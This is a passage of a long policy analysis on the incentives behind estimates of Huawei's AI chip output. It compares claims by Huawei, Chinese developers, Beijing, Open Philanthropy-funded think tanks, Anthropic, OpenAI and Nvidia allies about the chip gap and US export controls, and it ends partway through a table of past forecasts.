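Huawei has reasons both to talk up its chips and to play them down. Customers will spend months moving their software to Ascend only if they expect the chips to be good and to keep improving. But if Huawei looks too successful, Washington has more reason to tighten controls on its suppliers. Huawei doesn't disclose who makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it ships under its own name, possibly to protect its suppliers from such controls.

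Chinese AI developers benefit from saying they are short of chips when they want Nvidia chips or subsidies, and from sounding well equipped when they want customers. In *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026), Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, says that China has an incentive to look as if it might be blocking American chips. Doing so pushes Chinese companies towards domestic chips and may also "make Washington think that it doesn't need U.S. chips".

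### Huawei's concessions and boasts

On 27 August 2025 Tao Jingwen, a Huawei board member, told business customers in Guizhou that Chinese hardware companies should be able to largely overcome the American restrictions. He also said that the performance of a single card mattered less than results in use, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The next day Zhang Ping'an, who runs Huawei's cloud business, described using more space, bandwidth and energy to gain computing power. Both men were selling cloud services. Their arguments make more sense if individual Chinese chips are weaker than Nvidia's.

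Tao also gave a figure that anyone can convert. Huawei had installed 75.8 EFLOPS (75,800 PFLOPS) in Guizhou, using more than 238,000 Ascend cards:

- 75,800 PFLOPS ÷ 238,000 cards = about 0.32 PFLOPS per card
- 75,800 PFLOPS ÷ 0.989 PFLOPS per H100 = about 77,000 H100-equivalents

If he was quoting 16-bit speeds, which fits the older Ascends, Huawei's largest computing base in China had about as much arithmetic speed as 77,000 of Nvidia's 2022 chips.

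Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, was franker with journalists on 17 September 2026, the day Huawei announced its new roadmap. According to 董, Xu conceded that Huawei's chips might be less advanced but said their supply was at least secure. In the same answer he said Huawei couldn't make enough for China, let alone for export. He expected the shortage in China to last until 2029 or later, so by "secure" he evidently meant that no foreign government could cut off the supply.

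Xu was much bolder about large systems, saying Huawei's design could make a million processors work as one computer and questioning whether Nvidia could develop a comparable link technology. He put Huawei's bandwidth between racks at 0.8 TB/s, against 0.2 TB/s for Nvidia. Huawei is strong in links, but a million processors is what its design allows, and the largest cluster it was then installing and testing had 256,000 cards.

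Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip design arm, told the same journalists that the software gap with Nvidia had narrowed greatly and that parity was near. Yu's repairs to Huawei's serving software that summer suggest that Liao overstated the progress for ordinary users.

Xu's most believable claim is that there is a shortage, because rising prices and scarce memory also suggest one. Admitting it partly served Huawei's interests, though. A shortage makes the chips sound popular, and Xu used it to call for Chinese suppliers to expand faster.

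### Developers and other chip executives

Some of the most pessimistic Chinese statements are about AI models or other kinds of chips. At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, Tang Jie, chief scientist of the AI developer Zhipu, said the gap with the United States "may in fact be widening", according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). He was talking about AI models, not Huawei's chips, and his reason was that American companies had strong models they had not released.

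Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said at the summit that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and that serving customers used up most of what Chinese developers had. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI put the gap between the countries at only six or seven times. Lin was comparing individual labs, so both estimates could be right if the leading American labs hold an unusually large share of the world's chips. Alibaba wanted Nvidia's H200s at the time, which gave Lin a reason to stress the shortage, but it also makes its own AI chips, which his remarks did not promote. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful and thought the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese.

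In March 2026 Lee Haiming, an executive at the state-owned chipmaker Chongqing Xinlian, told an investment forum in Shanghai that China was five to ten years behind in automotive and data-centre chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip industry leaders admit the country lags five to ten years*. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's AI chips is shorter, at three to four years. But "data-centre chips" covers more than AI chips, and Lee's company is building a factory mainly for car chips. The forum was also meant to promote investment in Chinese factories, and a long lag is a good argument for that investment.

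DeepSeek has complained about chips for longer than most. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". When DeepSeek launched its V4 models in April 2026, it blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity" for the price of the Pro version, which cost up to 12 times as much as the smaller Flash. It expected that price to fall sharply once Huawei began shipping large Ascend 950 systems in quantity later in the year, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026).

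DeepSeek's prices are a partial check on its complaint about chip supply. In May it made a 75% discount on the Pro model permanent, well before Huawei was due to ship those systems in quantity, and didn't say whether its chip supply had improved. The headline of Caixin's *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms* (2026) points to another possible motive, the approaching funding round. A shortage was therefore probably not the only reason for the original price. But DeepSeek then decided to double its prices at peak hours from July, according to DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026). It would have had less reason to do this if it had spare chips at those hours.

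Liang seems to have boasted less to investors than a founder raising money might. *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he suspended a funding round in July because his private remarks about China's dependence on Nvidia had spread online. The round would have valued DeepSeek at about $71 billion. Bloomberg had not confirmed that the posts were authentic, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (2026). If they were, the remarks are better evidence than a public speech, since Liang didn't expect officials in Beijing or Washington to hear them. But he may still have emphasized scarcity to persuade investors, because DeepSeek wanted the money partly to buy more computing capacity.

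He also told investors that he expected Huawei to deliver training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Huxiu's *DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 更新强化编程与成本优势，昇腾预训练计划叠加中美政策限制* (2026) reported that DeepSeek called training on Ascend its biggest gamble. The article judged Chinese chips good enough for running models but unproven for training leading ones, and did not expect a full verdict before 2028.

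DeepSeek has a stake in how Huawei's chips are judged. Shan and Patel point out that Huawei needs a leading developer to prove its chips can do the work, while DeepSeek needs computing power it can't buy elsewhere. Each company therefore gains if the other looks strong.

MiniMax made the boldest claim from a developer in December 2026. It said that its M4 model generated 1,589 tokens a second per chip on the Ascend 950DT, matching rival models on Nvidia's GB300 systems (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). Those systems use the B300, which has twice the 950DT's memory bandwidth. But MiniMax was comparing different models. If M4 reads half as much data from memory per token as a rival, it can match that rival's speed on a chip with half the bandwidth. M4 also moves some of its working data to ordinary storage drives to save HBM. The result may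 well be true, but it could owe more to MiniMax's model than to Huawei's chip, and running M4 on both chips would show how much each contributed.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone who obtains an Ascend can take it apart and measure its dies, which is how investigators found the 910C's foreign parts. Anyone who has one can also run it, as Shan and Patel did with a 950PR and Yu did with a server of older Ascends. These tests are good evidence about one chip or server, but they can't show how many others Huawei made or how many it had to discard.

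Sales records help establish how many chips are sold. Cambricon's annual report will eventually make it possible to check forecasts of its 2026 output. McGuire reported a target of 300,000 chips, while *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026) gave 500,000. Customs data can reveal unusual trade flows but miss whatever smugglers don't declare.

A university procurement notice of 21 October 2026 listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Eight at that price would cost about 3.5 million yuan. That month, a source told Reuters that an eight-chip server had been offered for more than 6 million yuan. A server includes parts besides the chips, but the difference is a reason not to treat one seller's quote as the market price.

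Outsiders can't see SMIC's yields, Huawei's total output or most of Huawei's customer list. Without the yields, they can't settle what limits production. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Congress in April 2026 that the limit was the capacity to make advanced logic dies, while Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis say it is memory.

Huawei's own sales figures can sometimes set a minimum. David Wang, another rotating chairman, said in September 2026 that Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes" to more than 370 customers. He gave no breakdown and didn't say how many chips each contained, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Xu told journalists the same day that Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 of its 384-chip machines. If Xu's version is right:

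- 1,000 machines × 384 chips = at least 384,000 Ascend 910Cs
- 384,000 ÷ 370 customers = roughly 1,000 chips per customer

That fits Epoch AI's estimate of 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, but it would also fit a much higher or somewhat lower total. The average order is small for training a leading model, though a few buyers could have ordered far more than the average. If Wang was also counting smaller machines, the minimum would be lower.

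### Reading a roadmap

Huawei's roadmap advertises its chips, because developers deciding whether to rewrite software for Ascend want to know that faster Ascend chips are coming. The roadmap is also evidence of what Huawei expects to deliver. Customers plan data centres around its dates and can test the chips when they arrive, so Huawei would lose their trust if it made empty promises.

Huawei's roadmap gives the 950 a lower total processing performance (TPP) than the old chip. A company promoting its chips would not choose to announce a decline, so the figure probably reflects what Huawei's factories could make. The speeds promised for 2028 and 2029 deserve less weight, since Huawei has time to revise them. The roadmap also gives no production volumes, so it can't show that Huawei will make any of these chips in large numbers.

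Huawei made the 2026 announcement a week before President Xi Jinping was due to meet President Trump in Washington. The consultant George Chen said the timing underscored "Beijing's confidence and ambition", according to ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026). That reads too much into the date, because Huawei published its previous roadmap at the same annual conference, also in September.

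### Why Beijing turned Nvidia's chips away

Beijing has rarely explained its import policy in public, so most of what outsiders know comes from companies and unnamed sources. The policy first affected sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. In August 2025 Nvidia's finance chief said the company could sell $2–5 billion of H20s the following quarter if the political problems were resolved. It sold about $50 million worth, after Beijing raised security concerns about the chip.

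China also resisted the H200, which customs officials reportedly blocked in January 2026. In July Beijing prepared to let selected companies buy limited numbers if they could explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said this would "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" and buy time for Chinese chipmakers. By then, American officials were licensing more buyers, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Reuters, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips by mid-August.

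By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At $25,000 each, the chips would be worth $15 billion, several times what Nvidia had reported selling to China that year. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales to China, or the sources' number was too high.

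Observers have read the policy as confidence in Chinese chips (as Sacks did), as a bargaining move, or as protection for Huawei and its Chinese rivals. Each reading predicts something different:

| Reading | What it predicts | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in domestic supply | Chinese companies lose interest in Nvidia's chips, and Beijing needs no exceptions | The asking price of an H200 server roughly tripled in a year; Huawei could not meet demand; Beijing made exceptions |
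| Bargaining with Washington | Beijing relents when it gets concessions, probably around high-level talks | Beijing let in small numbers from the summer, but had not approved large imports by early November |
| Protection of Chinese chipmakers | Beijing is strictest where Chinese chips are good enough, and more lenient elsewhere | Officials reportedly allowed H200s for training and told companies to favour Chinese chips for inference |

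Confidence in domestic supply fits worst for 2026, though Beijing may be confident about later years.

Bargaining is harder to rule out. The timing counts against the idea that Beijing was holding out for a deal at the planned meeting between Trump and Xi, since the exceptions began before it and the larger stock was still on hold six weeks after it. But Beijing could have been holding out for something Washington had not offered, such as the looser controls on HBM that Beijing had asked for in 2025.

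Protecting Huawei explains the details best. James reports that most of each company's American-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 H200s had to stay outside mainland China. Chinese developers could then use the chips abroad while Huawei kept its customers at home. The refusal can also help China bargain, as Miller's remark implies, by making it look less dependent.

Six hundred thousand H200s have about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Epoch AI expected Huawei to produce in 2026. If the stock is that large, a good part of China's shortage that autumn resulted from Beijing's own policy.

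Beijing's handling of a weaker Nvidia product may be a better test of whether it is mainly protecting Huawei. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to Reuters. Huawei's 950PR resembles another card in that line, and Huawei aimed to make only a quarter as many 950PRs in 2026. If Beijing is mainly protecting Huawei, it should keep most of the Nvidia cards out.

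## Safety-focused researchers, their funders and American AI developers

Most of the estimates that put Huawei far behind Nvidia come from American research groups. Epoch AI and McGuire, who works at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), built the most detailed models. The Institute for Progress (IFP) compared Chinese and American chips, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated smuggling. RAND, a policy research organisation, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published much of the background research on chip controls.

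None of these groups sells chips, and none describes itself mainly as an AI safety organisation:

- Epoch AI is a non-profit institute that studies the trajectory of AI.
- CFR is a nonpartisan membership organisation that takes no institutional positions on policy, so McGuire's conclusions are his own.
- IFP is a nonpartisan think tank that wants to speed up scientific and technological progress.
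- CNAS is a bipartisan think tank on national security and defence.
- RAND is a nonpartisan non-profit that does much of its research for the US government.
- CSET studies how new technologies affect security.

Most of these groups share a funder, Open Philanthropy, which the term "safety-focused" fits better than it fits the groups themselves. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with a given amount of money. One of the funder's main causes is preventing catastrophes from advanced AI. It is not publicly known to have funded CFR's work on chips, but it has funded all the other groups above.

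Some research groups depend on funding from Open Philanthropy much more than others. It gave CSET $55 million to get started in 2019, and it has been a major funder of Epoch AI. It gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023, which was under 5% of RAND's revenue.

Open Philanthropy also has ties to Anthropic, the AI developer that lobbies hardest for chip controls. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined the company in 2025. These ties are a good reason to check the researchers' figures, but they are not evidence that a grant changed any of the figures.

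Some defenders of the controls also helped to make them. McGuire worked on technology at the National Security Council under President Biden, while the administration was expanding the controls. Tarun Chhabra, who led the council's technology work in those years, is now Anthropic's head of national security. Former officials know the subject unusually well, but their reputations depend partly on whether the controls worked.

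### How a bias could enter an honest estimate

The subtitle of McGuire's analysis, "Why Huawei Can’t Catch Nvidia and U.S. Export Controls Should Remain", combines a forecast with a policy conclusion. The forecast could be right even if the policy conclusion were wrong.

McGuire sometimes chose evidence that made the gap look larger. He cited DeepSeek's estimate that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, although tests published six months earlier by Huawei and SiliconFlow had put it at about 90% when running a finished model. But his totals don't use the 60% figure. They use total processing performance (TPP), a measure more favourable to Huawei, which puts the 910C at about 80% of an H100.

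His view of the controls may also have affected how he read Beijing's motives. He called China's refusal of Nvidia's H20 chip "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". He considered only one alternative, that Beijing didn't realise how short of chips it was. He didn't consider that Beijing might be protecting Chinese chipmakers, an explanation that fits its conduct in 2026 better.

On the other hand, McGuire's high case deliberately favours Huawei, and he used it again to calculate how much three million H200s would add to China's computing power. This made the H200s look less important, which weakened his argument against selling them.

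Epoch AI recommends no policy, but it attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to export controls. Some of its modelling choices raise its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output as a share of Nvidia's, and others lower it. The table shows the effect of each.

| Epoch AI's choice | Effect on Huawei's share | Share with this choice | Share with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures arithmetic speed, not memory bandwidth | lowers it | 3.8% | almost 6% |
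| Leaves the 950PR out of its case for Chinese-made HBM | lowers it | about 0.5% | 2.2% |
| Compares Huawei with Nvidia, not China with the United States | almost none | 3.8% | about 4% |
| Uses 16-bit speed for the 910C | raises it | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| Counts Huawei's target for the 950PR as output | may raise it | 3.8% | 3.3%, if Huawei makes 500,000 |
| Makes no correction for software | probably raises it | 3.8% | 2.9%, if Nvidia's customers use 40% of peak speed and Huawei's 30% |

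The second row makes the most difference. Epoch AI says that with only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei could make more than this without foreign memory, because the 950PR doesn't use HBM and Epoch AI thinks its memory could come from Chinese factories too. Adding the 750,000 950PRs to the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM gives about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.2% of Nvidia's 23 million.

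Epoch AI's summary includes the 1% figure and several ratios of arithmetic speed. The figures for memory bandwidth and price, which are better for Huawei, appear only further down. If Epoch AI has a bias, it shows more in this emphasis than in the model, where several choices favour Huawei. None of the alternatives in the table brings Huawei close to Nvidia.

Epoch AI also publishes its model's inputs, gives confidence ranges and labels its weakest estimate, on smuggled memory, as speculative. Readers who suspect bias can replace any input and see how the result changes.

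The inputs most worth testing are SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's HBM wafers and for the world's HBM output. Epoch AI uses both, and works out Nvidia's figure from the second. McGuire also cites SemiAnalysis. If CXMT's real wafer numbers were twice SemiAnalysis's figure, Huawei could make another 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026, and its share would rise from 3.8% to about 4.3%. For 2028, the estimate based only on Chinese HBM would double from 1% to 2%.

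SemiAnalysis sells research to investors and the chip industry and has praised Huawei's software and large systems, so it is unlikely to be biased against Huawei. But because both models draw on it, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

Reviewers can share assumptions too. Epoch AI thanks six people for feedback and doesn't give their affiliations. At least two, Josh You and JS Denain, are its own researchers. Another, Saif Khan, wrote early CSET studies of AI chips and export controls and later worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. Reviewers like these are good at finding technical mistakes, but they may be less likely to ask whether peak arithmetic speed is the right measure, which an engineer at a Chinese cloud company would probably ask at once.

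### A large chip gap and an urgent threat

The case for export controls is most persuasive if China is far behind in making chips but close behind in everything else. If China were hopelessly behind in AI, Congress would have little reason to give up chip sales, so advocates of controls don't always gain from making China look weak.

McGuire writes that the American lead in AI rests on computing power alone, and that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. He argues that Huawei does not threaten Nvidia, but that large sales of H200s would help DeepSeek and others catch up with American models much more quickly.

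Anthropic makes a similar argument. In May 2026 it published a policy paper urging democracies to defend their lead in computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Anthropic cited an analysis that put Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, but it also warned that Chinese developers remained close to the frontier.

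These claims are compatible, because one is about chips and the other about models. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind American ones. But if Chinese developers can stay that close while their country makes so few chips, chips may matter less than the advocates say.

Anthropic replies that Chinese developers get chips through smuggling and foreign data centres, and also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The claim about access is well supported, since China can use far more computing power than it makes. It is harder to tell how much distillation contributes. In a July 2026 statement, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch and can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American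 ones. If he is right, tighter chip controls would solve only part of the problem. Amodei asks for separate measures against distillation.

CNAS and Epoch AI both concluded that smugglers had brought large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, which makes the access gap smaller. A researcher who only wanted China to look far behind would have played this down. High smuggling estimates do help the case for stricter enforcement, though, so these groups may have an interest in that policy but not in any particular size of gap.

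People who want AI development to slow down have a different reason to welcome a large American lead. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the two countries are neck and neck, it will be rational for both to keep pushing ahead because the technology has so much economic and military value. A developer with a two-year lead could spend six months on safety tests and still be ahead, while one with a two-month lead could not.

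But warnings about China also make a slowdown harder to achieve, because any American company can reply that a pause would help Beijing. So someone who wants strict rules for American developers would do better to stress how far China lags in chips than how close its models are to American ones. Many supporters of export controls don't want a slowdown. IFP, for example, has argued against selling advanced chips to China while campaigning for faster technological progress at home.

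### Anthropic

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and controls that leave them short of chips help its business. It also needs enormous numbers of chips itself.

In January 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, compared selling advanced AI chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In July he wrote that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and should crack down on smuggling.

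Anthropic's interest seems to show in one figure. In *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese-made ones, a reasonable estimate slightly below McGuire's factor of five. But he also said that American companies' chips were "produced in far greater quantities—likely by two orders of magnitude", or about 100 times as many.

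Chhabra's footnote cites the Commerce Department's testimony that Huawei could make at most 200,000 chips in 2025. Nvidia sold about 4.5 million that year:

- 4.5 million ÷ 200,000 = 22.5 times as many chips
- 22.5 × 4 = 90 times as much computing power

The claim is roughly right for Nvidia's total computing power if one accepts the lowest published estimate for Huawei, but not for the number of chips. American companies would have had to make 20 million chips to reach 100 times Huawei's 200,000. Chhabra may have confused the two quantities. The two factors he gave multiply to a 400-fold gap in computing power, whereas McGuire's figures from the same month imply a gap of about 20-fold in his high case and more than 33-fold in his median case. If Huawei made 800,000 chips, as Epoch AI later estimated, Nvidia made fewer than six times as many.

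Anthropic's 2026 policy paper used much more careful numbers. The 4% and 2% it cited match the results of McGuire's high case, the one most favorable to Huawei, and imply a 25-fold gap in 2026.

Amodei has answered the charge that Anthropic uses national security to protect its business, though in a dispute about AI models, not chips. Critics had accused the company of wanting to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, many of them Chinese. He denied it but conceded that such a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition, but that has never been my goal". Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described him as trying to draw a narrow line between opposing such bans and supporting tougher controls on the most powerful systems. Chip controls also protect Anthropic from competition, whatever its motive, because they hold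 back its Chinese competitors.

There is some evidence that Anthropic's belief is sincere, because it has made sacrifices. According to Chhabra, it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese entities. It also left the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a large trade association, in September 2026. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reports that ITI had asked Congress to drop three bills that Anthropic supported: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, the last of which would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. But a company can still benefit from a belief it sincerely holds, and neither step is evidence that Chhabra's hundredfold figure is accurate.

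### OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon

OpenAI changed its position on chip controls several times, while Anthropic supported them steadily. If American developers supported controls mainly to hold back Chinese competitors, OpenAI should have been as steady as Anthropic. Except where noted, the dates below come from *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026).

- In March 2025, OpenAI told the administration that it supported keeping China under "strict export controls".
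- In October 2025, it sent the White House a letter seeking looser export rules in some areas, to help with testing AI for safety.
- In May 2026, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote to the leaders of Congress that computing power was the most critical resource for a nation. He asked for more of it for the US government and didn't mention chip sales to China.
- In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework with one line about strengthening export controls, which didn't name China.
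- In October 2026, congressional aides and lobbyists told Politico that OpenAI had stopped pushing for strict limits.
- In November 2026, OpenAI backed an effort in Congress to restrict China's access to AI chips, according to Seyfferth (2026), in *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China*, which cites Bloomberg.

OpenAI's changing stance on chip exports seems to have confused its own staff. After a news story about the change, the researcher Noam Brown asked "What is our policy on chip exports?" on an internal channel, according to The Information's *How Nvidia Uses Its Soft Power to Influence Customers and Shape Policy*.

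OpenAI has a strong reason not to anger Nvidia. OpenAI (2025) described plans for data centres with nearly 7 gigawatts of capacity, costing more than $400 billion over three years. Stan reports that Nvidia completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026, and agreed in August to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase of an Ohio data centre where Nvidia will be the only chip supplier. A lobbyist gave Politico another explanation, that nobody wanted to challenge President Trump at that moment.

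News of OpenAI's return to supporting controls came at almost the same time as Huang's resignation, when opposing Nvidia had become politically easier. The timing doesn't prove that the resignation was the reason, but Huawei's position hadn't changed enough in a few weeks to explain the reversal. OpenAI's statements are therefore a poor guide to the size of the gap. Nvidia's money doesn't always weaken a company's support for controls, though. Anthropic kept campaigning against Nvidia's sales to China after Nvidia announced in November 2025 that it would invest up to $10 billion in the company.

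Microsoft and Amazon buy Nvidia chips for their cloud businesses, and both also design their own AI chips. The Wall Street Journal reported that both companies supported the GAIN AI Act in late 2025, Microsoft publicly and Amazon in private talks with Senate staff. According to MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*, the bill would have required chip sellers to fill American customers' orders before selling advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. This would have put Microsoft and Amazon ahead of Chinese buyers.

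How much American buyers would gain from blocking sales to China depends on how many chips Nvidia would otherwise send there. An H200 has 141 GB of HBM and a B300 has 288 GB, so the memory in McGuire's hypothetical three million H200s would be enough for about 1.5 million B300s. That is a quarter of the chips Epoch AI expected Nvidia to make in 2026, and American developers would notice the difference. But at $25,000 per chip, Nvidia's third-quarter sales to China would amount to roughly 96,000 chips. Their memory would be enough for about 47,000 B300s, less than 1% of Nvidia's output, so blocking sales on that scale would do little for American supply.

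Most of the industry has sided with Nvidia in Congress. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that groups representing major AI companies lobbied hard against the chip bills. ITI, whose members include Google, OpenAI, AMD and Nvidia, argued that the Chip Security Act would reinforce the perception that American products can't be trusted. An ITI spokesperson called opposition to the bills the "broad consensus position" of its members. Individual members may not share that position, and OpenAI's later support for restrictions suggests that the consensus was not very firm.

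### The charge of ideological bias

Nvidia and its allies often blame the controls on "doomers", a disparaging word for people who think AI could cause a catastrophe. In 2025 Nvidia dismissed a Biden-era plan to limit chip exports country by country as doomer science fiction. That October David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that suited it. He has also portrayed effective-altruist donors, the groups they fund and the former Biden officials at Anthropic as parts of one network.

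One philanthropy has funded most of the research groups, and some of the same people have moved between CSET, the Biden White House, the think tanks and Anthropic. But Sacks's accusation in October was about AI regulation. To show that the researchers' estimates of Huawei's output are wrong, a critic would have to find an error in the numbers, because the researchers' connections don't prove there is one.

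The estimates don't follow the pattern that the charge predicts. The lowest published figure for Huawei's 2025 output, 200,000 chips, came from the Trump administration's Commerce Department. Epoch AI, whose effective-altruist donors might want Huawei to look weak, put the figure at 800,000. That is four times the government's figure and about the same as the estimate from IDC, a commercial market research firm.

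The same comparison can be made with numbers from people whose interest was opposite to the researchers'. Even if Huawei made three million 910Cs in 2026, in line with the White House officials' estimate, it would produce only about a tenth as much computing power as Nvidia. The choice of source can more than double Huawei's share, but this estimate is the most favourable to Huawei.

Support for the controls also doesn't depend on people who worry about AI catastrophes. Roll Call reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act 42 to 0. Curi notes that the conservative groups Heritage Action and American Compass supported the bills. FDD Action (2026), a hawkish foreign policy group, endorsed the AI OVERWATCH Act because it wanted to keep American chips out of the systems that support China's military and intelligence services. The Associated Press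 reports that officials across the political spectrum used the scandal at Nvidia to call for stricter controls. This range of support makes effective-altruist funding an unlikely explanation for the policy as a whole. It doesn't confirm the estimates, because politicians can agree on a bill for bad reasons.

### Researchers who doubt the controls

Some independent researchers question the controls without claiming that Huawei has caught up. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argues that the case for the controls depends on how fast AI will advance. It draws on a Foreign Affairs article by Tal Feldman and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser when the controls began. They distinguish a world where AI accelerates towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from one where progress levels off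 for a long time.

If AI is accelerating, a lead in computing power could turn into a lead in AI that China can't quickly copy. Sullivan and Feldman think the United States should then tighten the controls as far as it can enforce them. If progress levels off, China has time to copy what American developers have done, so holding back chips achieves less, and Nvidia's sales and the spread of American technology matter more. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, also treats whether AI is accelerating as central to the debate. It focuses on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

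Two people can therefore accept Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output and still disagree about whether to sell chips to China. Researchers who expect rapid AI progress are more likely to support export controls, and many of them also worry about AI safety. Their critics are right that beliefs about the future of AI influence the policy, but those beliefs don't enter the calculation of how many chips Huawei makes.

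Brookings also cites work by James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) on how earlier export controls often backfired and made it harder to keep a technological lead. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* takes the opposite view of the AI chip controls. It calls computing power almost certainly America's largest single advantage over China, and argues that without the Biden administration's controls, the first million-chip AI cluster would possibly, "perhaps even likely", have been built in China.

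That claim is hard to test, because Chinese developers are limited by money as well as by the controls. At $25,000 each, a million chips would cost $25 billion before the buildings, networks and power supply. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings. It could have paid for such a cluster, but the chips alone would have taken nearly half of that budget. Startups such as DeepSeek had far less to spend. McGuire attributes the low investment of Chinese cloud companies mainly to their lack of access to chips, which implies that they would have spent more if they could have bought more. Brookings lists limited capital as a separate constraint, especially for startups. If Brookings is right, Chinese companies would have bought fewer chips without the controls than CSIS and McGuire assume, and the controls explain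 less of the gap.

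## How earlier estimates turned out

If forecasters' interests distort their forecasts, their errors should favor those interests. Enough people forecast Huawei's output for 2025 and 2026 to test this.

The test is rough because the later figures are estimates too. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2025 production at 800,000 chips, and IDC puts its shipments at about 812,000, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). Huawei has confirmed neither number. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million Ascend chips of all types for 2026 is a forecast, because the year is not over. Epoch AI is also one of the groups whose interests are in question.

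### Forecasts of Huawei's output

Some of the forecasters had an obvious stake. Kessler's department runs the export controls, and McGuire defends them. The White House officials formed their view of Huawei while deciding whether to let Nvidia sell the H200. Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at the bank Mizuho, gave a figure for Huawei in a research note that made the case for Nvidia's shares, according to Saleem's *Mizuho*. Two other forecasts come from unnamed people whose interests are unknown. They spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Set to Test New Ascend 910D AI Chip* (2025), and to Bloomberg, whose story The Japan Times carried.

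| Year | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Interest | Forecast | Later estimate | Forecast as a share of later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Wall Street Journal's sources, in TrendForce | April 2025 | unknown | over 800,000 | 800,000 | 100% or more |
| 2025 | Rakesh, in Saleem | May 2025 | favours Nvidia's shares | over 700,000 | 800,000 | 88% or more |
| 2025 | Kessler, in Bloomberg Law | June 2025 | runs the controls | 200,000 | 800,000 | 25% |
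| 2025 | Blablová and Rahman, of Epoch AI | July 2025 | funder worries about AI risk | 400,000, Huawei's reported target | 800,000 | 50% |
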